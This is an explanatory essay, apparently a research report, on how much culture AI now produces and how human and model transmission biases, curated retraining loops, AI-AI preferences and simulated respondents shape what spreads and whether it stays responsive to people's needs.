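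### How much culture machines already make

AI systems now produce a large share of new culture, but people play or read much less of it than that share would suggest. The music figures below come from the streaming service Deezer, which uses its own software to detect AI tracks, as Wendel (2026) describes in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. The figures for new articles come from the marketing agency Graphite, in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* and *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* The figures for the web as a whole come from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 5.1 million pages from a public archive and corrected for the errors of AI detectors.

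| Material | AI share of what is available | Nearest measure of attention |
|---|---|---|
| Music on Deezer, October 2026 | More than 50% of new tracks on peak days | 1–3% of plays |
| New English-language articles, early 2026 | About 50% | 14% of articles that rank in Google Search |
| All web pages, August 2026 | About 24%, including pages that AI only edited | 11.6% of pages on the most-linked sites |

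Only Deezer counts what people play. It receives nearly 90,000 AI tracks a day and has made them harder to find by leaving them out of its recommendations. Wendel also reports that up to 85 per cent of plays of AI tracks in 2025 were faked to collect royalties. If that is still true, real listening to AI tracks could be below half a per cent of all plays.

Other services may differ. Wendel's *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (2026) reports that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026, nearly 57 per cent already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. Of the streaming users surveyed, 74 per cent thought they had none. These figures show that many people choose AI music without knowing what it is, but not that they listen to much of it, since a single track is enough to count.

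The figures for text are less certain. Links and search rankings are poor measures of readership, and the search figure is at least a year old, since Axios reported it in *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). Estimates of supply also differ. The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026) gives the Pew Research Center's estimate for July 2026, which is less than half that of Visokay and colleagues. The gap is probably partly because Pew looked for strong signs that AI had written a page, while Visokay and colleagues also tried to count pages that AI had edited and pages that the detectors had missed. Pew's figure rises to more than a third for pages published since the release of ChatGPT.

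The trend in the AI share of the web is clearer than its current level. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Nearly four-fifths of the growth since the end of 2021 came from the least-linked sites, such as those of small businesses and local clubs. Graphite finds that the AI share of new articles has stayed near half since early 2025. Both findings can be true because older human-written pages make up a shrinking part of the web even if the mix of new pages stays the same.

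For now, people make most of the music that Deezer's users play, and probably most of the articles that searchers find. People once made nearly all music and articles, and their share of the supply has fallen much faster than their share of the audience.

### Human work at one remove

One reply is that AI output is indirect human work. Models learn from texts, pictures and recordings that people made. Hintze attributes even the lighthouses largely to what people like to photograph. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) adopts the view of Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans (2025) that AI systems are better understood as a cultural and social technology than as humanlike minds. A library is also such a technology. Somebody who asks a model for a song about dementia draws on what thousands of carers, doctors and songwriters have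 written.

Past work often meets present needs. Most of what any generation sings, cooks and reads comes from earlier ones. If an allergy becomes common, a model trained years before can still supply many recipes without the allergen.

Old texts can help predict how people will respond to new events. Guilbeault and colleagues cite research by Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans (2024), who used a language model trained on text from an earlier period to simulate political partisans. The simulation forecast arguments and attitudes that real partisans expressed in later crises. This is good evidence that a record of the past contains more than a list of past opinions. But partisans write a great deal about what they think, and it would be harder to simulate a group that has written little or a problem that nobody has yet described.

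Guilbeault and colleagues also argue that such forecasts are getting worse. Models used to describe culture from outside, but now they also produce it, so culture changes in ways that the old record doesn't cover. Their comparison to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle is only an analogy, but if they are right, past human work becomes a poorer guide to the present as AI makes more of the culture. New models also learn partly from web pages that older models wrote, which moves them even further from what people contributed.

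The allergy shows that past work can't alert people to a new problem. An old collection of recipes may contain the remedy, but it doesn't record that more people are now falling ill. Somebody has to get sick, suspect the ingredient and tell others. Guilbeault and colleagues describe an unresolved debate about whether AI systems could ever have anything like bodily experience. Even if they could, they would experience only their own condition and would still have to learn from people what hurts people.

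AI systems do get this information from living people. People type their troubles into chatbots, and many systems can search current web pages. A woman who tells a model how her father mistook her for a stranger last week, and asks for a song about it, has done much the same job as the planners in the experiment by Li and colleagues. Even if the model writes every line, her contribution makes the song responsive to what happened to her, and the older human work in the training data only helps to produce it.

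This suggests that people could give up most creative work and culture would still respond to their needs, as long as they kept supplying the problems. They might not even have to ask, since a company could search millions of conversations for common complaints and have AI write songs, stories or advice in response. Whether such a culture stayed responsive would depend on people continuing to describe their problems, and on the company choosing to address even those that aren't profitable.

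## How human memory and imitation filter what spreads

Most of what people create never spreads beyond its maker. A song, technique or warning enters a culture only if other people pass it on, and they forget part of what they hear, alter some of the rest and copy certain people more readily than others. Researchers call these tendencies transmission biases. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, describe such biases as neither good nor bad in themselves and expect them wherever people choose among cultural variants.

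Suppose a woman moves to a fishing village and has to learn where and when to fish. She hears far more advice than she can use. What she does depends on what she remembers and whom she copies.

### What people remember

People tend to keep some kinds of material and lose others, a tendency called content bias. Someone may forget a tide table within a day but will probably remember that a crew drowned off the north rocks and that its skipper was having an affair. Psychologists study content bias with transmission chains, in which one person reads a story and retells it, the next person retells that version, and so on. The review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reports that bad news survives these chains better than good news, social information better than other kinds, and details that fit stereotypes better than details that don't. Retelling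 also simplifies stories and removes expressions of doubt, according to earlier research cited in *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026).

Bad news is often also threatening or disgusting, so *From Storytelling to Facebook* tested the three qualities separately. In the first experiment, 1,080 people in chains of three retold short stories. Each story had two versions that differed in one detail. In the disgusting version of a story about a hospital outbreak, for example, the disease came from contaminated faeces. Negative and threatening details survived better than neutral ones, but disgusting details did not. In the second experiment, people only said whether they would share the stories online. Negative stories still had an advantage, but threatening ones no longer did. Some of the filtering therefore seems to depend on people having to remember and retell a story, which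 sharing it online doesn't require.

### Whom people copy

A newcomer to fishing can copy the crew that brings in the most fish, which is success bias. If she can't see the catches, she can copy the skipper whom everyone else respects, which is prestige bias. This is a reasonable shortcut because respected people are often skilled, but she may also pick up the skipper's views on unrelated subjects such as medicine. In *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives*, Berl, Samarasinghe and colleagues (2021) had people listen to a creation story in a high-prestige or a low-prestige regional accent. The accent affected what listeners recalled, but several content biases had more influence.

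She can also follow the majority. If 60 per cent of boats go out at dawn and each newcomer copies one boat at random, 60 per cent of newcomers will go out at dawn and nothing changes. Conformity, as researchers use the word, means adopting the commoner practice more often than its share would predict. Boyd and Richerson modelled it in 1985 with the formula

p' = p + D·p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

p is the share of people who follow a practice, p' is the share among the next group of learners, and D is the strength of conformity, from 0 to 1. One way to derive the formula is to let each learner observe three people picked at random. With probability D the learner does what most of the three do, and otherwise copies one of them at random. When p = 0.6, a learner has a 64.8 per cent chance of observing three people of whom most go out at dawn. If D = 0.5, half the learners follow the majority they observe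 and half copy at random, so p' = 0.624. After ten rounds the share is about 97 per cent.

When p is below one half, the last factor is negative and rare practices become rarer. Suppose 5 per cent of boats carry a new and safer winch. With D = 0.5, conformity alone cuts that share to 2.9 per cent in one round. Success bias can offset this. If it adds B·p(1 − p) to the formula, where B measures how strongly people respond to better results, the winch spreads only if B is greater than D(1 − 2p), which is 0.45 here. A conformist village will therefore keep a harmful practice as readily as a good one until an alternative is visibly much better or already common.

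An alternative can also spread because it is easier to learn or remember. Guilbeault and colleagues cite transmission experiments by Muthukrishna, Morgan and Henrich (2016) in which minority variants that fitted human minds better beat majority ones.

### Fitting minds and serving interests

Success bias is the most directly connected to people's interests, since it spreads whatever seems to work. But it responds only to visible results. Fishers can see the size of today's catch on the quay but not the damage to next decade's fish stock, so copying the most successful boat can contribute to overfishing.

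Paying attention to threats can be sensible even when most warnings are false. If a needless day in harbour costs £200 and a lost boat costs £50,000, it makes sense to heed any storm warning with more than a 1 in 250 chance of being right. Acerbi and Stubbersfield give this kind of explanation for why people attend to danger. The same tendency also spreads false rumours about strangers or medicines, where acting on the warning may do more harm than ignoring it. In PsyPost's *OpenAI's ChatGPT exhibits a surprisingly human-like transmission chain bias* (2023), one of the study's researchers says he would want an AI adviser on climbing to emphasise storms, but would not want a news summary to exaggerate threats.

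Memory and imitation serve people's interests only when people happen to notice and copy what is good for them. This occurs often enough to matter, because people who copy successful people can acquire skills that none of them could have invented.

### Why retellings converge

People also change what they pass on, often in the same direction. The anthropologist Dan Sperber and others have built a theory of culture around this fact. They use the term "cultural attractors" for the forms that retellings tend towards from many different starting points. Jansson (2026), in *The dynamics of cultural systems*, contrasts this emphasis on how people transform what they learn with Boyd and Richerson's emphasis on selective copying.

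Suppose a rumour spreads through the village that a boat's engine has failed. People who hear "failed" retell it as "exploded" 10 per cent of the time, and people who hear "exploded" tone it down to "failed" 2 per cent of the time. In a long chain of retellings, the share of versions with an explosion approaches 0.10/(0.10 + 0.02), or 83 per cent, whatever the first person said. After 20 retellings it is already 77 per cent. If both tendencies were ten times weaker, the share would still approach 83 per cent but take about ten times as long.

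As a story passes along a chain of retellers, the original has less and less effect, and the final version mainly reflects the retellers' habits. Li and colleagues note that researchers can therefore use long chains to infer biases in individual learners. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes experiments in which people learned a small artificial language from the previous participant's output. The first version contained unpredictable variation. Each learner had only a weak tendency to make the language more regular, yet the variation eventually vanished.

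### When language models do the retelling

A language model that summarises a story for someone takes the place of a person retelling it. Acerbi and Stubbersfield tested the January 2023 version of ChatGPT on material from five earlier experiments with people. They asked it to shorten each text, then to shorten its own summary, for three steps in all, and ran each chain five times.

ChatGPT showed the human bias in all five experiments. In a report on running shoes, threatening statements, such as a warning about sprained ankles, had a survival rate about 52 percentage points higher than other statements. The advantage was 32 points for social over non-social information, 12 for bad news over good and 6 for details that fitted gender stereotypes. ChatGPT also gave most ambiguous events a negative outcome. For example, it was more likely to make a man who took an old woman's bag a thief than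 a helper.

A model has no evolutionary history of avoiding predators, so Acerbi and Stubbersfield trace these biases to training text, which people had already filtered. ChatGPT's biases did not fully match people's. It favoured gossip over other social information, whereas people had kept both equally well. It also favoured stereotypes from the first step, while in the human chains details that broke the stereotype survived better at first. Most of the change happened in the first summary, so ordinary use, such as asking for a single summary, is enough to produce it.

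Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran longer chains of 50 steps with six models. They started from 20 texts and told the models to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. For properties such as length or positivity, they fitted a straight line,

final value = I + s × initial value.

If s is between 0 and 1, repeated chains approach the attractor at I/(1 − s), and 1 − s measures the attractor's strength. In an invented example, positivity runs from −1 to 1, I = 0.3 and s = 0.4, so the attractor is at 0.5. A gloomy text that starts at −0.8 ends the first chain at −0.02 and the second at about 0.29, while a cheerful one that starts at 1 ends them at 0.7 and 0.58.

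Perez and colleagues found that toxicity, meaning rude or abusive language, had the strongest attractors and fell quickly towards zero. Attractors were also stronger when instructions left the models more freedom. Some effects appeared only with repetition. In one comparison, a Mistral model's first outputs were less toxic than a small Llama model's, but after nine steps the Llama model's were much less toxic.

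Ghafouri and Ferrara used a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, and ran chains of 100 steps. At each step, they told the model to share the important parts with the next AI agent. Of the 26 facts and qualifications in a 195-word news story about a plan to renovate three libraries, 8.8 survived on average, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. The city's name always survived, but quotations and hedges usually disappeared within three steps.

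Other texts in the study moved towards an even, moderately confident tone. Ten passages about artificial sweeteners began anywhere from extremely tentative to absolutely certain, and all ended near 4.4 on a ten-point assertiveness scale. A balanced essay on data privacy kept an average of 0.91 of its three views, and the remaining text often described "pillars" or "frameworks" instead of people who disagreed. An excited post about a new job fell from 5.05 to 1.50 on a seven-point scale of emotional intensity.

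A summary can keep a negative fact, such as a sprained ankle, without its alarmed tone, so these results need not conflict with the human-like bias toward bad news found in 2023. Acerbi and Stubbersfield measured which facts survived, while the later studies mostly measured tone. Human retelling tends to favour emotional material, so the newer models differ from people on tone. They are more like people in which arguments they keep. When four arguments about housing or campus speech competed in one text, Gemini retained more of the two that Ghafouri and Ferrara had classed as persuasive based on earlier research, largely regardless of which side they supported.

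The results of such experiments depend heavily on the instructions. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) re-examined a study in which rumours passed almost intact along a chain of 15 AI agents that had been told to be as accurate as possible. It repeated the experiment without that instruction and concluded that the accuracy came from the prompt. Ghafouri and Ferrara's instruction to share the important parts likewise encourages a model to leave things out. Real messages also rarely pass through 100 machines, although the early losses are fast enough that a few steps could cause much of the loss.

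### Machines that follow a majority

People who invent categories for unfamiliar things tend to arrive at similar ones, even when their individual preferences differ. Guilbeault and colleagues cite work with Andrea Baronchelli and Damon Centola in which weak individual biases predicted the categories that large groups settled on. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli found something similar among AI agents in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025). Pairs of agents repeatedly chose a name from a list and earned a reward if they matched. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds, yet whole populations came to share one name. Some names became the shared choice far more often than by chance, even where individual agents had shown no preference at the start. A small group that stuck to a different name could also get the rest of the population to adopt it.

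Conventions can therefore arise among machines without any person copying them. In this game the result was harmless, since any name would do.

Models also copy reported human behaviour, but not as the conformist formula describes. In *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), models given accounts of experiments in which people had shown a bias tended to show it too. Social proof, the habit of choosing what others choose, weakened but did not vanish when it meant losing money. For loss aversion, it made little difference whether the report was based on fewer than 50 people or more than 10,000. Conformity loses much of its usefulness when it ignores how many people are being copied. Models reproduced human tendencies even after reading papers that presented them as mistakes.

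Language models introduce some distortions that people do not. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), people and models guessed how members of different social groups would interpret ambiguous material. People exaggerated real differences, while models also produced differences with no basis in the groups' answers. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) found that models asked to imitate survey respondents linked sharing misinformation to believing it much more tightly than real respondents did. People often share a story because it is funny or useful to them, and the models' imitations largely miss this.

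Models reproduce the human preference for certain facts and some of our tendency to follow what other people do. Recent models don't reproduce our preference for emotional content, and they add a uniform tone and some stereotypes. A calmer summary could help the village by stopping a panic, but it could also hurt by leaving out anger and fear, which are among the ways people signal that something is harming them. Ghafouri and Ferrara found that human readers rated the machine-relayed texts as more credible than the originals but remembered fewer facts from them.

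### When people copy machines

Go players learned from AlphaGo, but they were experts with years to study it. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether ordinary people would adopt a machine's strategy and keep using it after the machine was gone.

The 1,155 participants played a game of ten moves through a network of positions, where each move won or lost points. Always taking the best immediate reward earned at most 2,000 points. A better strategy accepted three early losses of 50 points to reach a region where every move earned 400, for a maximum of 2,650. Few people think of this strategy because it requires losing points first.

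The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines that had learned the game by trial and error. Later players saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from, without being told which were machines. They watched and repeated that player's moves, then played new networks, so memorising a route did not help.

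Among the 600 players in the all-human populations, one discovered the better strategy and four others learned it from that person. In 9 of the 15 mixed populations, people used it in every later generation, while in the other 6 they learned it and then lost it. Ninety per cent of the first learners chose a machine to copy, and between 30 and 50 per cent of players in each later generation could describe the strategy in words.

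Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine's discovery lasts in human culture if people would rarely find it themselves, can learn it, and can see that it works. In their pilot studies, people found simple strategies without help but could not pass on strategies that needed long, exact sequences of moves, which supports the first two conditions. In a computer simulation, the benefit from machines disappeared when learners copied others at random, which supports the third.

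This is good evidence that success bias can work on machine-made culture as it does on human inventions. But every player had a score that measured exactly what the players were paid for. Advice about marriage or diet has no such score, and its effects may take decades to appear.

Learnability also matters only if people have to learn. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has not given biologists a new intuition for how proteins fold, but biologists can still use its predictions. If the newcomer asks a machine each morning where to fish, the whole fleet can follow the machine's strategy without anybody understanding it. Human memory would no longer limit how complicated the strategy became, and nobody could continue it if the machine stopped.

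### Advisers and companions

Much human culture passes through ordinary conversation, and young people now have many such conversations with AI. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Sixty-eight per cent had asked AI for advice, and 33 per cent had used it as a companion. In a survey across 11 countries by the organisation Young Life, a similar share had an AI companion, and most of them found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives (Crossmap News, *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion*, 2026).

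People may ask for advice without following it. About 93 per cent of Gallup's respondents had at least one strong friendship in person, so most still have people to copy. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but the survey doesn't show whether loneliness leads people to AI companions or the reverse.

When people learn from chatbots instead of peers and elders, they lose some evidence about whether the advice is good. A newcomer to a fishing village can see whether the skipper who advises her comes home with fish. An uncle who recommends a risky loan may be visibly in debt. A chatbot may know more than the uncle, but it has no life of its own to inspect, so its users have to judge it by how it sounds or by how things turn out for them.

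Learners may also lose variety if they all consult the same AI system. Suppose 100 newcomers each ask a different elder, and each elder independently has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. About ten newcomers will go wrong, but they can see the others doing better and copy them. If all 100 instead ask one AI system with a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, only two go wrong on average, but whenever the system is wrong, all 100 are wrong together and have no more successful neighbour to copy. This example overstates the problem, because different users get somewhat different answers, but success bias works only when people are doing different things.

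Some young people have less to lose by turning to an AI adviser. Gallup found that those with no friendships, in person or online, were especially likely to lack a trusted adult outside the family. An AI adviser might give them information that nobody else would. It can also help a teenager whose whole village holds the same mistaken belief about contraception, since conformity makes it hard for a better idea to get started there.

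People may also have to learn how to copy well. Researchers in Boyd and Richerson's tradition suggest that natural selection helped to produce habits such as following prestige or the majority. Jansson cites evidence, reviewed by the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, that children may instead learn these habits through social interaction. If Heyes is right, children who take most of their questions to a chatbot will get less practice at judging who is worth copying, and success bias may protect them less even if they have many neighbours to watch.

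## Whether choosing among AI-made options is enough

People could stop making culture and still choose among what AI makes. Suppose AI writes every song on a music service. A listener types a short request, hears several versions and keeps one, and the company trains its next model on the songs listeners kept. Suppose also that the songs don't change what listeners like. Would their choices alone keep the music responsive to them?

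Image generators already work much like this. Midjourney produces four pictures for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. JourneyDB, a dataset for training image models, includes only pictures that users enlarged.

### How picks train the next model

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves that a loop of this kind gives people more and more of what they prefer. Each round of the paper's model has three steps.

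1. The current model produces K options, each independently of the others.
2. A user picks one. Every option has a level of appeal, a, and the user picks it with a probability equal to its share of the menu's total appeal. An option with twice the appeal of another beats it two times out of three.
3. Developers train the next model on the picked options alone, and it reproduces them in exactly the proportions in which users picked them.

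If menus are very large, a style that makes up a share p of the current output will make up a share

p' = p·a / ā

of the next, where ā is the average appeal of the current output. Each round therefore multiplies the style's odds by its appeal relative to everything else.

Suppose that 10 per cent of the songs are ballads, and that listeners find ballads twice as appealing as the rest. The odds of a song being a ballad start at 1 to 9 and double with each round of selection. Ballads make up 64 per cent of the songs after four rounds (odds of 16 to 9) and 93 per cent after seven (128 to 9).

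Average appeal rises towards the highest level that the first model could produce. Nobody has to plan this, or even know that the company retrains its model. Ferbach and colleagues also show that, with very large menus, the loop has the same effect as reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training models on people's ratings. These results are the best formal support for the idea that people could stop creating and only judge.

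The proof assumes that all users judge by one fixed scale, that appeal has an upper limit, and that a model can learn any mixture perfectly. It also assumes that the first model at least occasionally produces something close to the best. Under these assumptions, choosing can make a rare good song common, but it can't produce a song that the first model would never have written.

### Why variety disappears

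In the experiment by Hintze and colleagues, pictures drifted towards lighthouses and cathedrals with nobody choosing among them, but variety also disappears here, where people choose at every step. In the large-menu case, each round raises average appeal by the variance of appeal (a measure of how much it differs from song to song) divided by the average. When 10 per cent of songs are ballads, the variance is 0.09 and the average is 1.1, so the average rises by about 0.08. It stops rising when only the songs tied for the highest appeal are left, in this case the ballads, because appeal no longer varies.

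Smaller menus slow this process but do not stop it. Developers can stop it by adding human songs to the training data in every round. The table shows the share of ballads in the model's output if 10 per cent of human songs are ballads.

| Rounds | No human songs, very large menus | No human songs, menus of four | 10% human songs, very large menus | 50% human songs, very large menus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
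| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 18% | 15% | 17% | 14% |
| 4 | 64% | 44% | 52% | 22% |
| 7 | 93% | 79% | 75% | 24% |
| Long run | 100% | 100% | 82% | 25% |

Including human songs in the training data preserves variety but lowers average appeal, which settles at 1.25 when half the data is human and approaches 2 when none is. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the output stays within a fixed distance of the human data, but for menus of four their proof holds only when more than three-quarters of the training data is human.

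They also tested the loop on a generator of small pictures in ten classes. In each round the generator made 50,000 pictures, and an image classifier, standing in for human users, selected 2,500. When the classifier favoured planes, the output collapsed to planes within ten rounds. When it favoured any picture that it could classify confidently, some classes still crowded out others, although the rule was not meant to favour any class. When real photographs made up two-thirds of the data, the classes stayed roughly equal and the average score rose before levelling off. The results fit the theory, but no humans made the selections.

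The loss of variety matters most when outside events change people's needs. After 20 rounds without human songs, fewer than one song in 100,000 is not a ballad. If an epidemic then makes the other songs twice as appealing as ballads, ballads remain the majority for another 16 rounds. In practice the other songs might never return, since a batch of 50,000 would probably contain none of them. If half the training data had been human songs, three-quarters of the output would still be songs other than ballads. Choosing among AI-made songs therefore satisfies fixed tastes very well, but it gradually removes the alternatives that people would need if their situation changed.

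In this model, the mix of human songs is the same in every round, so an old archive would preserve variety just as well as new work would. But only new work could contain a kind of song that the archive lacks.

### Listeners who disagree

Real listeners have different tastes. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) extend the model to several tastes, with each pick based on one taste chosen at random. They prove that if two tastes favour clearly different things, both kinds of output survive without any human data. Each kind's share of the output approaches the share of picks based on the matching taste, so if one taste decides 30 per cent of the picks, the things it favours should make up about 30 per cent of the output.

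Their image experiments only partly support this. They used ten classes, as Ferbach and colleagues did, and software again made the choices. The table gives their diversity scores as the number of equally common classes that would produce the same score.

| Tastes governing the picks | Effective number of classes |
|---|---|
| One | 1.0 |
| Two, split 30:70 | 1.0 |
| Two, split 40:60 | 2.2 |
| Two, split 50:50 | 3.0 |
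| Five, split equally | 5.4 |

If the 30 per cent taste had kept its share, the effective number would have been about 1.8. Instead, the output was nearly as uniform as under a single taste. Disagreement protects variety, but it did not protect this sizeable minority in the experiment.

The way a company combines choices also matters. The theorem requires each pick to follow a single taste. A company that averages everyone's ratings into one score is again using a single scale, and may end up with songs that nobody dislikes or loves.

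### How much information a pick carries

Choosing one of four options conveys at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information, as much as answering two yes-or-no questions. Singling out one song from a million possibilities takes about 20 bits, so it requires at least ten such choices, even if each set of options divides the remaining possibilities evenly.

A pick carries less information when it is predictable. If busy listeners keep the first of four versions 97 per cent of the time and each of the others 1 per cent, a pick carries about a quarter of a bit on average.

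Companies can still learn common tastes in detail from millions of choices, but they learn much less about needs that none of the options meet. Suppose a woman whose father has just mistaken her for a stranger is offered four love songs. If she picks the least unsuitable one, the company will record that she likes it. It would learn far more from one typed sentence about her father.

A "none of these" button would raise the maximum information per choice only from 2 bits to 2.3, but it would show the company when listeners rejected all four options. In the model by Ferbach and colleagues, one option is always chosen, even if every listener finds all four unpleasant. The proof therefore guarantees that people get more of whichever option they like best, but not that they like it much or that it is good for them.

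### Who decides what is on the menu

People can't pick protest songs if a company never offers them. In the loop, a style with a share of zero stays at zero, no matter how much people would have liked it.

*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) models a less absolute form of control. The AI's owner first filters its outputs according to the owner's preferences, and the public then chooses which of the released outputs to share and keep. If the owner's and the public's favourites overlap, only the outputs that both favour survive. If there is no overlap, the owner's favourites survive, and the public determines only which of these become most common.

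This last result depends heavily on the assumption that the next model matches what the owner selected. If the public's picks counted equally in training, each option's appeal to the owner would be multiplied by its appeal to the public. Suppose one song has an appeal of 4 to the owner and 1 to the public, a second has 3 and 3, and a third has 1 and 4. Their products are 4, 9 and 4, so the second song would win, although it is neither side's favourite. The company also decides whose selections to train on, and that matters more than who filters first.

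In a test with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the owner favoured replies of three or four words and the public favoured five or six. The average reply length settled at about four words. Falahati and colleagues interpret this as the public refining the output within the owner's range. But the result is also close to a compromise, so it is weak evidence for the owner's dominance.

### Hurried users and frequent users

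People often don't choose carefully. UCLA Anderson Review's *AI from AI*, a summary of research by Castro, Gao and Martin, describes how users in a hurry accept a first answer that is good enough, even when it isn't quite what they wanted.

*Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) models AI use as a trade-off between effort and getting the result one wants. Users can accept the AI's default, spend effort explaining what they want, or do the work themselves. Those with common tastes accept the default and lose little, while those with the most unusual tastes work without AI. Users in between end up with results furthest from what they wanted.

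A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a listener loses one point for each step between the default song and the song she wants, or she can lose three points by explaining herself and get the song she wants. A listener one step away accepts the default and barely minds. A listener five steps away explains herself and gets her song. A listener two and a half steps away accepts the default, even though it is quite different from the song she wants.

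If the company then trains on these results, the accepted defaults count as evidence of what people want. The default becomes even more typical, and unusual requests take more explaining. Castro and colleagues call this a "death spiral". If everyone uses the AI and tastes vary only within fixed limits, all outputs eventually become the same. If people can opt out, their own work prevents this by keeping some variety in the training data. In the researchers' simulations, variety then falls and recovers in cycles, as users with unusual tastes give up on the AI and produce different work that is used to train the next model.

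Easier ways of explaining oneself also help, if they improve fast enough. Castro and colleagues also find that leaving unusual tastes out of the training data hurts people with those tastes and barely benefits the majority, who would have accepted the default anyway.

Some people also have more influence because they make more choices. A person who generates a hundred pictures a day has a hundred times the influence of someone who generates one, and people who never use the service have none. Ferbach and colleagues note that the raters behind one widely used set of picture ratings came mostly from rich, educated, Western countries, and suspect the same of JourneyDB. In the experiment with two tastes, a group that made 30 per cent of the picks lost almost everything it favoured, so people who use the service less could lose much of what they favour.

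### When AI does the picking

Software already makes many of these selections. Recommender systems are usually designed to keep users engaged, as Han and colleagues describe, often by matching their past behavior. Language models now judge other models' answers, and AI agents can read, search and shop for people.

In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) tested whether such agents would choose as people do. They collected 109 product advertisements written by people and had language models write new ones from lists of each product's features. They then showed both advertisements for each product to the same models or different ones, and asked them to recommend one to an imaginary client. The researchers repeated the test with abstracts of scientific papers. The published version, *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), concludes that AI assistants would favour people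 who use AI to write over people who don't.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results for five models from the original data. All five preferred the products that GPT-4 had described, choosing them between 77 and 95 per cent of the time. Human judges chose them 36 per cent of the time.

In the loop described above, this difference reverses the direction of change. Suppose that half of all advertisements are in GPT-4's style and menus are very large. After three rounds, choices like those of the human judges would reduce that share to 15 per cent, while choices like those of the least partial of the five models would raise it to 97 per cent.

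The case for bias is weaker for scientific abstracts. In the 2024 version, the human judges, a small group of research assistants, also preferred GPT-4's abstracts 60 per cent of the time, so the models may have chosen them partly because they were better written. Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, points out that nobody told the models who had written what, so they may have reacted to something other than AI authorship.

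Żatuchin's analysis supports that doubt. A model preferred its own text by only about 2 percentage points more than its general preference for AI text would predict, a difference that could be due to chance. The models seem to share a preference for a certain kind of prose. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and so has a commercial interest in the question, but the analysis uses public data that others can check.

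A taste shared across models is more worrying for culture than each model favouring its own prose. With favouritism, people who used different assistants would pull culture in different directions. With a shared taste, changing assistants helps less, and the loop comes closer to the single-scale case, in which variety disappears. The five models date from 2024 or earlier, but Żatuchin also cites a study of AI search engines by Wu and colleagues, which found that Gemini, GPT and Claude shared 79 to 84 per cent of their rules for preferring one web page over another.

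The order of the options also affected the models' choices. In the runs that recorded the order, one model chose the first option 11 per cent of the time and another 92 per cent. In the typical run, order alone decided about 40 per cent of the comparisons. A hurried person who takes the first acceptable answer has a similar weakness, but saves time by doing so.

### Simulated listeners

A company could instead use a model to predict what people would choose. Market research firms such as Qualtrics have begun to offer panels of simulated respondents. A studio or record label could use these panels to help decide what to make before any real person sees or hears it.

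In *Tastes without distinction*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models simulate musical taste. They gave three models the age, sex, race, ethnicity, education and income of 9,249 Americans who had answered a 2012 survey about 17 kinds of music, along with whether each person lived in a city. The models then answered the music questions as each person repeatedly, which produced 554,940 simulated respondents.

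Simulated respondents liked between 40 and 46 per cent of the genres on average, compared with 24 per cent for real respondents. About 19 per cent of real respondents liked folk music, compared with 82 per cent of those simulated by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A record label that relied on this simulated panel would greatly overestimate demand for folk music.

The models also got wrong which tastes go together. Liking blues was associated with liking classic rock among real people (0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1), but barely among simulated people (0.04). Liking hip-hop and liking bluegrass had almost no association among real people (0.07) but a strong one among simulated people (0.61). Across all 136 pairs of genres, the simulated associations had almost no correlation with the real ones (0.06).

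Many of the errors followed stereotypes. Income barely predicted whether real respondents liked classical music, but simulated rich people liked it much more than simulated poor people. Women in the survey liked country music more than men did, but this difference nearly disappeared in the simulations. White, richer and better-educated respondents were slightly harder to simulate, so the errors can't be explained simply by models being more accurate about privileged groups.

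Newer models may do better, and seven facts are very little information about a person. A music service, by contrast, has a record of what each listener has played. The study is therefore good evidence against guessing people's tastes from their social group, but it doesn't show that an assistant with a record of someone's own choices over years would fail in the same way.

### When an assistant's choice is still one's own

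Delegating a judgement doesn't always distort it. If a listener tells an assistant never to play songs with racist lyrics, the assistant applies her own judgement each time it skips one. The instruction may even serve her interests better than her clicks would, if she tends to click on things she later wishes she had avoided.

Han and colleagues describe research on budget votes in which AI delegates learned from absent voters' past votes and voted in their place. In simulations, the outcomes matched those of a full turnout, and minorities got what they wanted more often than without the delegates. Unlike Ma's simulated listeners, these delegates worked from people's own decisions.

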